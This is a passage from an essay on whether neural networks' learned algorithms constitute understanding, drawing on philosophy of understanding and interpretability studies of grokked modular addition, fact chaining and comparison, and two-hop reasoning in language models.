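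Their main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem about groups. Addition on a dial with 12 marks is a group, and for this dial the theorem implies that the number of marks *a* for which *a* + *a* + *a* = 0 is a multiple of 3. McKay's method is to list all ordered triples that add up to 0, such as (1, 4, 7). There are 12 × 12 = 144 of them, because the first two numbers can be anything and they determine the third. Moving the first number to the end gives another triple on the list, so the triples fall into sets of three, except for those with all three numbers the same. Since 144 is a multiple of 3, the number of exceptions must also be a multiple of 3. The exceptions are (0, 0, 0), (4, 4, 4) and (8, 8, 8).

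Every step is easy to check, but a reader may wonder why anyone would think of rotating triples. McKay's introduction explains this by starting with the case of 2. On the dial, 1 pairs with 11 to make 0, 2 with 10, and so on up to 5 with 7. This leaves 0 and 6, which pair with themselves. Since 12 is even and the pairs use up an even number of marks, the number left over must be even. Rotating triples applies the same idea to three numbers. Hamami and Morris say that a reader who lacked this information had failed to reproduce the first decision in the plan. Their account has the advantage that it can locate a failure exactly. It also allows for degrees of understanding, depending on how much of the tree a reader has reconstructed.

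The proof can also illustrate a what-if question: what happens to the argument if 4 replaces 3, given that the theorem is about prime numbers? The numbers 1, 5, 1, 5 add up to 0, but rotating them produces only one new arrangement, 5, 1, 5, 1, instead of three. The step that sorts the lists into sets of equal size therefore fails. Hamami and Morris do not require a person who understands a proof to answer such questions, although they expect an expert usually could.

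They think their account is compatible with Avigad's, because he describes the state of understanding and they describe how someone reaches it. They disagree with him about scope. They sort his eleven abilities into three groups. Giving an overview, picking out the key steps, motivating those steps, saying where the hypotheses matter and relating the proof to a simpler one all concern the plan. Defending the steps and generalising the theorem belong to verification. They suggest that the other four, which include giving examples and restating the proof, may reflect general mathematical skill.

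Avigad mentions their proposal in his 2026 chapter but does not respond to it. Judging from the rest of the chapter, he would probably say that reconstructing a plan is itself an important ability, but not the only one that counts. He would probably also disagree with their treatment of the four remaining abilities, since he writes that understanding a proof includes being able to discover others like it.

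That answer seems right. Someone who reconstructed the plan as a student and has since forgotten everything still meets the condition, taken literally, that she "has been able to" reconstruct it. To exclude her, the account would have to require a current ability. The plan account also applies only to proofs and similar arguments. A network that adds numbers is not given a proof, and its training involved no planner whose decisions it could reconstruct. But the contrast between checking steps and knowing their purpose is relevant to language models that read or write explanations. A model that can confirm each step of an explanation may be unable to identify which step would fail if a condition changed.

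### Five questions for a learned algorithm

The abilities that recur in these accounts can be turned into five questions. The first two, about unseen cases and new settings, come from Hills's requirement that a person reason correctly about similar cases. The third, about what-if reasoning, comes from Woodward and Grimm and, for mathematics, from Avigad's point about hypotheses. The fourth is about explanations. Hills and Avigad include giving them, and Hills adds following them. The fifth, about reasoning backwards, comes from Hills's requirement that a person find the right reason for a given fact. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also mention correcting course after a setback and criticising incorrect practice, which both involve tracing an error to its cause.

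| Question | Example with addition on the dial | How a system might pass without the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system handle unseen cases? | What is 55 + 71, if that sum was not in the training data? (13) | The training data contained 71 + 55. |
| Does it answer what-if questions? | What would 55 + 71 be if the dial had 100 marks? (26) | It learned the table for 100 marks separately. |
| Does it apply the principle in a new setting? | A shift starts at 22:00 and lasts seven hours. When does it end? (05:00) | It memorised common sums with times. |
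| Can it explain, or follow an explanation? | Why does 55 + 71 give 13? (The total is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn.) | It repeats a sentence from a textbook. |
| Can it reason backwards, from result to reason or from error to cause? | A pupil answers 14. What did she do wrong? (She subtracted 112, the highest number on the dial, and not 113.) | Its training data described the same mistake. |

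What-if questions and new settings are easy to confuse. A what-if question changes a condition, so the right answer may change, whereas a new setting keeps the principle and changes the wording, format or subject. Someone who understands arithmetic on a dial should be able to handle both, but a system might handle only one.

Diagnosing the pupil's mistake is a better test of reasoning backwards than asking which number added to 55 gives 13, because the system has to compare a wrong procedure with the right one. Asking for the missing number isn't enough, since that is only subtraction, which a network could learn as a separate task without connecting it to addition.

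Some systems, such as the addition network, cannot take every question as input. Researchers could train that network further on a dial with 100 marks and see how quickly it learns, but that would test how well it learns, not what it could already do.

In 2024, Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt proposed a benchmark for scientific understanding in both people and machines. They too treat understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks. Their tests cover three levels: retrieving relevant information, arranging it into an explanation, and working out what would change under other circumstances. The last two levels correspond to explaining and answering what-if questions. The five questions leave out retrieval, because a system can know many facts about addition without having learned to add. They also separate unseen cases from new settings, which matters for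 networks that generalise within one narrow format, and they add reasoning backwards.

The benchmark and the five questions also serve different purposes. The benchmark would let researchers compare a chatbot with a physics student by their answers alone, so it suits systems that can hold a conversation. The five questions are for cases where researchers have found a learned algorithm and can check whether an ability depends on it.

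### Whose ability a test measures

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove separate three easily confused questions: what understanding is, what it is about, and who or what has it. They remark that philosophers have written very little about the third. With a learned algorithm, at least two things could have the understanding, the circuit and the model that contains it.

Suppose a language model contains a circuit for addition. The circuit combines activations that represent two numbers into activations that represent their sum. Other components extract the numbers from the words of a question and turn the result back into words. Because the circuit does not process words, it cannot explain anything, and this does not count against it. If the model can explain the sum, that ability belongs to the model as a whole.

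Researchers can isolate a circuit and measure how well it handles unseen sums. For the other abilities, they have to test the whole model and then find out what the circuit contributes, for example by disabling it and repeating the questions. If the model can no longer add but still explains correctly how to add, its explanations do not depend on that circuit. If it fails at both, the circuit may support both abilities, or disabling it may have disrupted components that do something else.

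Sometimes the test applies to more than the model alone. When a model picks up a rule from examples in a prompt, the test applies to the model together with its prompt. If a chatbot sends its sums to a calculator program, the combined system has the ability to add, and the chatbot's correct answers are not evidence that the model has learned an algorithm for addition.

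## A network that grokked modular addition

The addition network is small enough for researchers to describe in full. Nanda and colleagues worked out how it gets from 55 and 71 to 13 and confirmed their description by intervening on the network. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a network with this procedure meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so. Assessing that claim requires knowing the procedure and the abilities that come with it.

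### The algorithm

The network treats each number as a rotation. On a dial with 113 marks, one step is about 3.2°, so 55 is a rotation of 175.2° and 71 is a rotation of 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, a full turn plus 41.4°, which is the position of mark 13. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the same mark.

The network represents a rotation by two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. It also uses several circles at once, which turn at different speeds. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step is *k*/113 of a turn. Let *w* stand for the angle of one step on that circle, 2π*k*/113. The embedding, which is the network's table of values for each input symbol, converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these values into the coordinates of the sum, using the angle-addition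 formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 55 and 71 with *k* = 1, the first formula gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722). This comes to 0.75, the cosine of 41.4°.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer *c*, from 0 to 112, a score:

score of *c* = the sum, over several frequencies *k*, of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

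A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. For *c* = 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is 126 − 13 = 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so 13 gets the maximum score on each one.

One slow circle would not be enough. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, so a small error elsewhere in the calculation could make the network output 14. Faster circles separate neighbouring numbers better. With *k* = 40, one step is about 127°, and 14 scores only −0.61.

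Faster circles have a different weakness. The *k* = 2 circle, for example, turns twice for each turn of the dial, so numbers half a dial apart land on almost the same point. The candidate 69 is 57 steps away from 126, slightly more than one full turn of this circle, so it scores 0.998. But with *k* = 1, 57 steps is about half a turn, and 69 scores almost −1. When the network adds the two scores, 69 gets about 0 and 13 gets 2.

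The frequencies 1, 2 and 40 are only examples. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer, 13, scores 5, while 14 scores about −2 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Some networks use a different algorithm called "Pizza", which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also found. Related periodic representations also appear in large language models.

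### Evidence that the network uses it

Nanda and colleagues tested their description of the algorithm by replacing parts of the network with the values the description predicts. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the output of a simple trigonometric formula did not change the network's accuracy.

The researchers also isolated ten combinations of MLP activations, which carry a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten halved the network's average error, while removing them made the network do worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. The algorithm accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The other 5% doesn't seem to help, since the error falls when the researchers leave it out. Researchers have described few circuits in larger models this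 completely.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of waves in networks without attention heads. Its main example is a dial with 23 marks and a network with 512 units. Each unit's weights follow a single wave, and together the units cover all 11 possible frequencies.

He and colleagues also explain how imprecise units can produce a precise answer. Each unit's output mixes the correct signal with errors that depend on the starting angle of its wave. Among units with the same frequency, these angles are spread evenly round the circle, so most of the errors cancel when the network adds up the outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. They prove that two errors remain in an idealised version of the network. For 5 + 9, it also gives 10 (5 + 5) and 18 (9 + 9) about half as much support as the correct answer,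 14.

They also tested whether the algorithm depends on the exact filter the MLP applies to its values. After training, they replaced the filter with other functions. The network still got every sum right when it squared the values, but when it cubed them, its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. According to their analysis, the algorithm needs only the part of the filter that treats a number and its negative alike, and cubing has no such part.

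### When the circuit forms

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the error. To follow the circuit, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output at many points in training and measured how this affected its performance on the training sums.

During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the examples), the network memorised its training sums and did not depend on these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, removing them did more and more damage, although the network was still no better at unseen sums. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. The researchers call these phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The sudden improvement known as grokking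 therefore came after the network had built its circuit.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) also found that useful structure forms early, but it studied the final layer separately from the rest of the network. The earlier layers got steadily better at separating sums with different answers, even while test accuracy was low. The final layer adapted faster, but mostly to the training sums, so its answers to the others were wrong.

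He and colleagues describe one stage of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. In the first generalisation stage, training still strengthens the main frequency in each unit while weight decay removes the others. In the second, weight decay causes most of the change. Before generalisation begins, the network can answer only its training sums and the same sums in reverse order. Answering the reversed sums takes no further ability, because the network adds its two inputs together before doing anything else, so their order cannot affect its answer.

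*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that grokking only sharpens an algorithm the network already has. Some of its evidence comes from networks that got only 0.4% of sums right because their training data contained so many wrong answers. The researchers took the angles of the main waves from these networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. But because the researchers gave the idealised networks the right form, the experiment shows that the weights contained suitable angles without showing that the original networks could use them to add.

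It is less clear why training produces this structure. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a simulation in which the training error stayed at exactly zero and the network could change only by reducing the size of its weights. After about 1,000 steps, the network began to generalise, and its representations of numbers formed circles. So pressure towards small weights can be enough to produce the structure, but it may not be necessary. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint, but Chou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay, while its weights were growing.

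Which frequencies a network uses depends on chance. According to He and colleagues, each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned outgrows the rest. This doesn't explain why waves appear at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) treats the circuits as established but points out that earlier work had not fully explained why training on sums leads to them. It looks for the explanation in the statistics of the training examples.

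### The five questions

The network correctly answers nearly all of the roughly 8,900 sums outside its training data, and the circuit explains why.

The network's vocabulary is too small for the other four questions, so nobody can ask it about another dial or the end of a shift, and it cannot explain its answers. A researcher can tell from the algorithm what would have to change for a dial with 100 marks. The number 113 affects only the size of a step, which the embedding and scoring weights determine, while the angle-addition formulas hold for any angles. In principle, the researcher could rewrite those weights and keep the middle of the network. But the researcher, rather than the network, would then have worked out what follows from the change.

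The scoring step only ranks the possible answers by comparing each one with the sum, although this may look like reasoning backwards. The low score for 14 does not show that a pupil who gave this answer had subtracted 112 instead of 113.

### Reusing the learned weights

Researchers can still test whether what the network learned is useful beyond addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on one operation modulo 97 until they grokked. They then froze part of each network and trained the rest on another operation. The frozen part was either the embedding, which represents the numbers, or the attention heads and the MLP, which combine them.

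An embedding from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but neither embedding worked well for multiplication. The middle layers from addition did help with multiplication, and those from multiplication helped with addition.

Furuta and colleagues suggest that addition and multiplication share an algorithm that exploits their symmetry, meaning that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter in either. Another possible explanation is that multiplication modulo 97, without zero, is equivalent to addition modulo 96, as Power and colleagues pointed out. A new embedding could handle the renamed symbols and the new step size, and the old middle layers could then combine the angles as before. Nobody has tested this second explanation directly.

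Frozen middle layers from a subtraction network did not help with addition or multiplication, and they failed even when Furuta and colleagues trained a new embedding for subtraction itself. A difference in algorithms can't explain that last failure, because the task was the same. It may simply be hard to train a new embedding to work with frozen layers. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether two operations share an algorithm.

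The researchers measured how much of the table a network needed to grok harder operations. Some of the results for parts taken from an addition network are below.

| New operation | Trained from scratch | With the embedding from addition | With the middle layers from addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2*a* + 3*b* | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| *ab* + *b* | 50% | failed | 30% |
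| (*a* + *b*)³ | 30% | 30% | failed |
| *a*³ + *ab* | 90% | failed | failed |

The weights from addition help the network learn simple combinations of *a* and *b*, but they often hinder it on operations with cubes. Someone who understood addition could use it to calculate (*a* + *b*)³, because the first step is to add *a* and *b*. The network never learned (*a* + *b*)³ with the middle layers from addition, although an untrained network could learn it from 30% of the table.

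Chou and colleagues ran a similar test with arithmetic modulo 113. They took networks trained on addition, froze everything except the final layer, and fitted a new final layer for subtraction. Networks that had grokked did better on unseen subtractions than networks trained with a method that removed the delay before generalization. This suggests that networks that have learned to add can still differ in how useful their internal representations are for a related task. They call the finding preliminary and propose no mechanism for it.

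How a network represents numbers at the start of training also affects how it learns. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), starting with embeddings from a weaker model that had not fully learned to generalise shortened the delay. The benefit of a representation may depend on the operation. Binary representations made the late jump in accuracy less sharp for modular addition, but not for modular multiplication.

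A single network can also learn several operations together. Furuta and colleagues trained one to add, subtract and multiply, but it needed a larger share of each table than it would have for one operation alone. Networks trained separately on addition and subtraction look quite different, but in the shared network both operations produced the same pattern of waves in the output. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that operations in a shared network generalise at different times. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), one network grokked addition after 17,900 steps, multiplication after 24,800 and *a*² + *b*² after 30,500. Although multiplication is largely addition with the symbols renamed, this network could not multiply as soon as it had learned to add.

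In all these experiments, the network was trained on the new operation. The results show how much the old weights help or hinder learning, but none shows a network applying addition in a new setting without further training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the transfer of what grokked transformers have learned as still largely underexplored.

### Whether the circuit amounts to explanatory understanding

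Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding. They argue that it embodies explanatory connections, which are real because they rest on true trigonometric identities. It also brings many separate facts under one principle, so the network no longer has to store each one. Beckmann and Queloz take the network's success with unseen sums as the sign that the circuit gives it the inferential abilities Hills and Grimm associate with grasping something. They add that the circuit meets several conditions for justification, since it covers many cases, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favours simplicity.

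The argument is strongest on unification, because the same formulas produce all 12,769 answers and the interventions show that the network depends on them. Beckmann and Queloz also describe this as compression. That is true of the description of what the weights do, which needs only five frequencies and a few formulas, but not of the weights themselves. Going by the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give, the network has about 226,000 weights, or almost 18 for every entry in the addition table, so storing the table would take fewer numbers.

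The claim about explanatory connections is weaker. Khalifa and Strevens, two of the philosophers cited for it, require a person to know or grasp an explanation, and a system can embody a connection without grasping it. A sundial embodies a true connection between the sun's position and the time of day, but few people would say it understands why the shadow moves. The appeal to simplicity has a similar problem, because the preference for simple solutions came from the researchers, who chose to use weight decay.

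The network lacks at least four of Hills's six abilities. Let *p* be the fact that 55 + 71 gives 13 modulo 113, and let *q* be the reason, which is that the sum is 126 and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network cannot follow an explanation of *p* or give one. It also cannot supply the reason for *p*, or for a similar fact, because it can output only numbers.

The network can reach the right conclusion in similar cases, since it answers unseen sums. Whether it can also conclude *p* from *q* is debatable. It receives only two numbers and isn't told that their total exceeds a full turn by 13, but its circuit calculates the answer from the way the rotations wrap round. On a generous reading, it therefore has two of the six abilities. Success on the training sum alone would not show even that it can conclude *p* from *q*, because the network could answer such sums from memory before it grokked.

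Grimm's account is more favourable to the network. He expects someone who understands a result to be able to say how it would have differed in other circumstances. The network can meet this test for changes to the two numbers, since it gives 14 if 72 replaces 71. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that these are the changes that matter, because the answer depends on the two numbers. But the answer also depends on the number of marks and on the operation, and the network cannot work out the new answer if either changes. Besides, replacing 71 with 72 only gives the network another sum to do.

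So the network's success with unseen sums demonstrates at most two of Hills's abilities and part of what Grimm describes. A teacher could assume that a pupil who succeeded also had the other abilities, but Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, warn against assuming this of large language models, which rely on many parallel mechanisms. The inference is even less safe for the addition network, which cannot receive as input the questions that would test the other abilities.

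The circuit is good evidence for what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, in which one procedure replaces many memorised facts. It does not show that the network has explanatory understanding in Hills's or Grimm's sense.

### A table with all the answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up each response in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz mention it because some critics think language models work in roughly this way. Nobody could build such a table for ordinary conversation, but a table for addition on the dial needs only 12,769 entries. A complete table would give the same answer as a perfectly accurate network to every possible question.

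This is a problem for anyone who thinks both that understanding consists in abilities and that the network understands addition better than the table does. Avigad holds that a theory of understanding can ignore how a system implements its abilities. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object to rote success only because it is narrow, and the network's success is just as narrow. On either account, the network and the table get equally little credit for understanding.

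The circuit enabled the network to produce about 8,900 correct answers that nobody had given it, whereas someone has to work out every entry in the table beforehand. But on an account like Hills's, understanding depends on what someone can do now, so this history cannot count in the network's favor.

The circuit also affects how the network responds to damage and further training. Removing any of the five frequencies makes the network's predictions worse overall, whereas deleting one entry from the table loses only that answer. In the transfer experiments, parts of addition networks helped in learning some other operations, and a bare table of sums contains no such parts. An ability account could count this transfer if it included what a system can learn with a little more training. That would change Hills's account, since her six abilities are things a person can already do at will.

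At epoch 9,000, shortly before it groks, the network has most of the circuit but lacks the ability. Memorised answers still interfere with the circuit, and the network gets most unseen sums wrong. Queloz and Beckmann's newer proposal requires a sound circuit that the system uses when it should and that controls the output. This excludes both the table, which has the ability but no such circuit, and the network at epoch 9,000, whose circuit does not yet control the output. But the proposal is no longer a pure ability account, because it also specifies how the right answers have to come about.

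A defender of ability accounts can reply that the table matches the network only because the task is so small. No table, however long, can hold the sums of all whole numbers. A system that could add any two of them would need a general procedure, and a test with numbers too large for the table would distinguish that system from the table without anyone looking inside.

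## Two grokked reasoning tasks, only one of which carries over to new facts

Both numbers in an unseen sum have already appeared in many of the addition network's other sums. Reasoning about facts allows a harder test, because a system may have learned a fact without ever using it in reasoning. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* on two tasks, chaining facts and comparing them. The networks grokked both tasks, but only the comparison network could apply its rule to facts it had never used in reasoning.

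### The two tasks

In the chaining task, the network has to combine two facts that share a middle term. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964. It has to answer immediately, without first writing "Michelle".

Wang and colleagues generated random facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations out of a possible 200, and each relation led to another entity. The network saw all 40,000 single facts in training. It also saw chained examples, but these used only 38,000 of the facts. These 38,000 are the practised facts, and the other 2,000 are the unpractised ones. The main experiment used 7.2 chained examples per practised fact, or about 274,000 in total, which is less than half of the chains those facts allow.

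The network, a standard transformer with eight layers, got more than 99% of its training questions right after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never risen above 9.2%, but it was close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on chains of two unpractised facts stayed at zero through two million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

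The delay depended on the ratio of chained examples to practised facts. Adding more data by including more entities at the same ratio did not change it. With 18 chained examples per practised fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training examples. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies this idea to questions about real people and places, adding data to induce grokking.

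The comparison task has 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes, and each attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. The network is given an attribute and two entities and has to say how the entities compare. For age, the possible answers are "younger", "older" and "contemporary". A tenth of the 20,000 single facts never appeared in a training comparison. The network grokked this task too, but this time it also succeeded on comparisons that used those facts.

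### How the network chains two facts

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks. They decoded intermediate states by feeding them directly into the network's output step and noting which token scored highest. They also swapped states between runs on slightly different questions.

The question about Barack's wife has three tokens: "Barack", "wife" and "born in". The network answers it as follows:

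1. The layers up to layer 5 look up Barack's wife and store "Michelle" at the position of "wife".
2. The position of "born in" still holds that relation at layer 5.
3. The layers after layer 5 combine "Michelle" with "born in", look up the second fact, and output 1964.

A transformer runs through its layers once, in order. By the time "Michelle" is available, the early layers have finished, so the later layers need their own copy of the fact that Michelle was born in 1964. Training favours storing this copy only if the fact serves as the second step in some chained example. A fact that was never practised this way stays in the early layers, where the network can use it to answer "When was Michelle born?" but cannot reach it in the middle of a chain. Wang and colleagues found the correct middle entity and second relation at layer 5 even when the facts were unpractised, so the chain fails after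 that point.

Before the network grokked, "Michelle" could already be decoded from its internal state, but swapping that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking, so the network was probably recalling each chained answer whole at first. The circuit is more efficient because it stores each single fact at most twice, and weight decay favours efficient solutions.

Wang and colleagues tested only chains with two unpractised facts. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also tested chains with one unpractised fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added a network that runs the same four layers twice. Zhang and colleagues' results are below.

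| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Network that repeats its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect, after a delay | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later still | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network fails whenever the second fact in a chain was not practised in that position during training. When Ye and colleagues used a fact only as the first step of training chains, the network could not use it as the second.

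They call the success with unpractised first facts "illusory". When the network reads "Barack" and "wife", it has no access to the tokens that follow, so it looks up the first fact just as it would for a single question. The result has to represent "Michelle" in the form that the later layers use, and whether it does depends on the training data. The forms matched when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

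Calling the success "illusory" seems too harsh, because a general rule requires using one stored fact both alone and in combination, and the comparison network succeeds for the same reason. But the success is fragile, since it depends on the 80% share. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) did not find it. In its experiments, a fact worked in a given position only if it had appeared there in training.

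### How the network compares two facts

Suppose Ana's age is 12 and Ben's is 7, and the input is "age", "Ana", "Ben". The layers up to layer 5 look up both ages in parallel, placing 12 at Ana's position and 7 at Ben's. Separately, the network collects the three possible answers at the position of "age". The later layers compare 12 with 7 and select "older".

Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so both can happen in the early layers. The network stores each fact there, whether practised or not, and needs no second copy.

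The later layers of this network also have an easier task. They work only with pairs of values, not with Ana or Ben, and 20 values make just 400 ordered pairs. At 7.2 comparisons per practised fact, training contained about 130,000 comparisons, enough for each pair to appear about 16 times for every attribute. The network may have learned the order of each pair separately, for example that 12 comes after 7, without any general grasp of order, and it would still handle unpractised facts. Leaving some pairs of values out of training and then testing the network on them could show whether it has that general grasp.

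In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values and gave only some of their comparisons with other entities. If Ana is older than someone aged 11 and younger than someone aged 13, she must be 12. The grokked network got 99.3% of comparisons between two such entities right, where guessing would get a third. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, got at most 37.3% with the relevant facts in their prompts. The grokked network also gave most of the missing values correctly when asked for them directly.

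This comes closer to reasoning backwards than anything the addition network does, since the values explain the comparisons. But the network learned these values over a long training run, because they reduced its errors. The experiment does not show that it could work out Ana's age from comparisons it had just received.

### Giving the later layers access to the facts

Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so that the later layers could use the early layers' copy of each fact. The network then learned to chain unpractised facts, although this took much longer than with practised ones. Zhang and colleagues got similar results on real facts in ordinary language, with 66% accuracy on chains of two unpractised facts in one network and 62% in another. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that networks that repeat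 their layers can also follow longer chains than any in their training if they run extra repetitions, though too many make the answers worse.

Sharing weights does not solve the problem for facts added later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* took weight-sharing networks that had already grokked and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain, but they failed when it was the second step, even though they had found the right middle entity. To use it there, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples, including chained ones. So the later stage can have access to a store of facts and still be unable to use a newly added one.

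In one variant, the training data included chains with the originally unpractised facts as second steps. Accuracy on unseen chains rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the middle entity could not be decoded from the intermediate layers. This network memorised the new facts in fine-tuning but could not chain them with old ones. Judging by its accuracy curve alone, it would have seemed to have learned the same thing as the others.

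Standard networks can also improve without shared weights. Zhang and colleagues found that when a standard network answers a single question, its early layers produce the answer and the later layers just pass it on, so training on single facts doesn't train the later layers to look anything up. The researchers retrained only the later layers on the unpractised facts, replacing the words with the network's internal states for the entity and the relation. They used no chained examples, yet the network became much better at chains with an unpractised second step.

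Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a standard network to chain unpractised facts with complete accuracy by changing only the training data. They showed the network each single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Michelle, born in, 1964". This moves "Michelle" to the position where the middle entity appears in a chain. The network failed on the unpractised facts when only those facts had placeholders, and it could not chain any facts when the training data contained no chained examples.

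The experiment used a small world of 200 entities. With the original 2,000 entities, accuracy improved but had not reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the new format to chaining, so the unpractised facts can benefit too. Their evidence for this hypothesis about the network's internals is its accuracy.

### Larger models and written-out reasoning

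Large language models have the same difficulty with facts they learn separately in fine-tuning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also contained questions that combined two such facts, with answers, about 450 other couples. The models knew the single facts and did well on new two-fact questions when they could write out the middle step, but they did no better than chance when they could not.

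Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but performance stayed close to chance. Storing the facts in the right order should have helped if the circuit in the small network were the full explanation. One possible reason it did not, suggested by Zhang and colleagues' analysis, is that a layer that learns a fact from its written form may be unable to use it when the entity arrives as an internal state.

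The models did better when one of the two facts came from their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. If the model had already met the fact about Python's creator in many contexts, this resembles the small network's success with an unpractised first fact. The models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B solved chaining puzzles after 20 examples in the prompt, and gives evidence that it found the middle entity first.

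It is less certain that large models generally work in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) investigates the question, and the updated text of *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a finding that the final answer can become decodable before the middle entity does. This finding is only about decoding, but it is a reason not to assume that large models contain the small network's circuit.

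Writing out the middle step avoids the problem of the second copy. Once the model has written "Michelle", the word is part of its input, and the calculation starts again from the first layer, where the single fact is available. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) trained networks on the same chaining task with written steps, and the networks generalised to unpractised facts. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, however, networks that wrote out their steps never generalised to first entities missing from the training chains, and results for some other gaps varied between training runs.

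### Whether the rule is present but cannot reach the facts

The chaining and comparison networks both grokked, and researchers have traced a circuit in each. Both would score perfectly on a test of new combinations of practised facts. The question about unseen cases should therefore be answered separately for new combinations and for facts the system has not reasoned with before.

Hills's account requires the second kind of success. The father in the fire story can reason about his friend's drawer as soon as he hears what is in it. The chaining network can answer "Who is Barack's wife?" and "When was Michelle born?" but still fail on "When was Barack's wife born?" because its training never used the second fact in a chain. It has the knowledge by any ordinary test, so a list of the facts it knows would not predict the failure.

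One could argue that the network has learned the rule for chaining and only lacks access to some of the facts. Good evidence supports part of this. The network finds the right middle entity, and Zhang and colleagues repaired many of the failures without showing it another chained example. The placeholder experiment also supports this, since the network needed chained examples to learn chaining, but none that contained the unpractised facts.

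But the rule is quite limited. It passes the result of one lookup to a second lookup, which covers only the facts that training has placed within its reach. When Venuto and Venuto gave placeholders to only some of the unpractised facts, the network generalised only partially. A pupil who had to rehearse each fact in a special format before she could reason with it would not yet have learned to chain facts in general, even if her method was sound. On an account based on what a system can do now, the standard network has the ability to chain practised facts, while the comparison network's ability extends to every fact it has learned.

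## Rules picked up from examples in a prompt

The chaining and comparison networks learned their rules over many thousands of training steps. A language model can also pick up a rule while it reads a prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt contains 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, many models will complete 3+3= with 7. Such sums are probably very rare in training data, so the model has to get the rule from the prompt. Researchers have traced some of the components that do this, and their experiments show how much of a rule a model picks up.

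### Copying a name

The induction circuit only copies. When a text mentions Michael Jordan, one head records at "Jordan" that the previous token was "Michael". If a later sentence begins with "Michael", the induction head uses that record to find "Jordan" and copy it.

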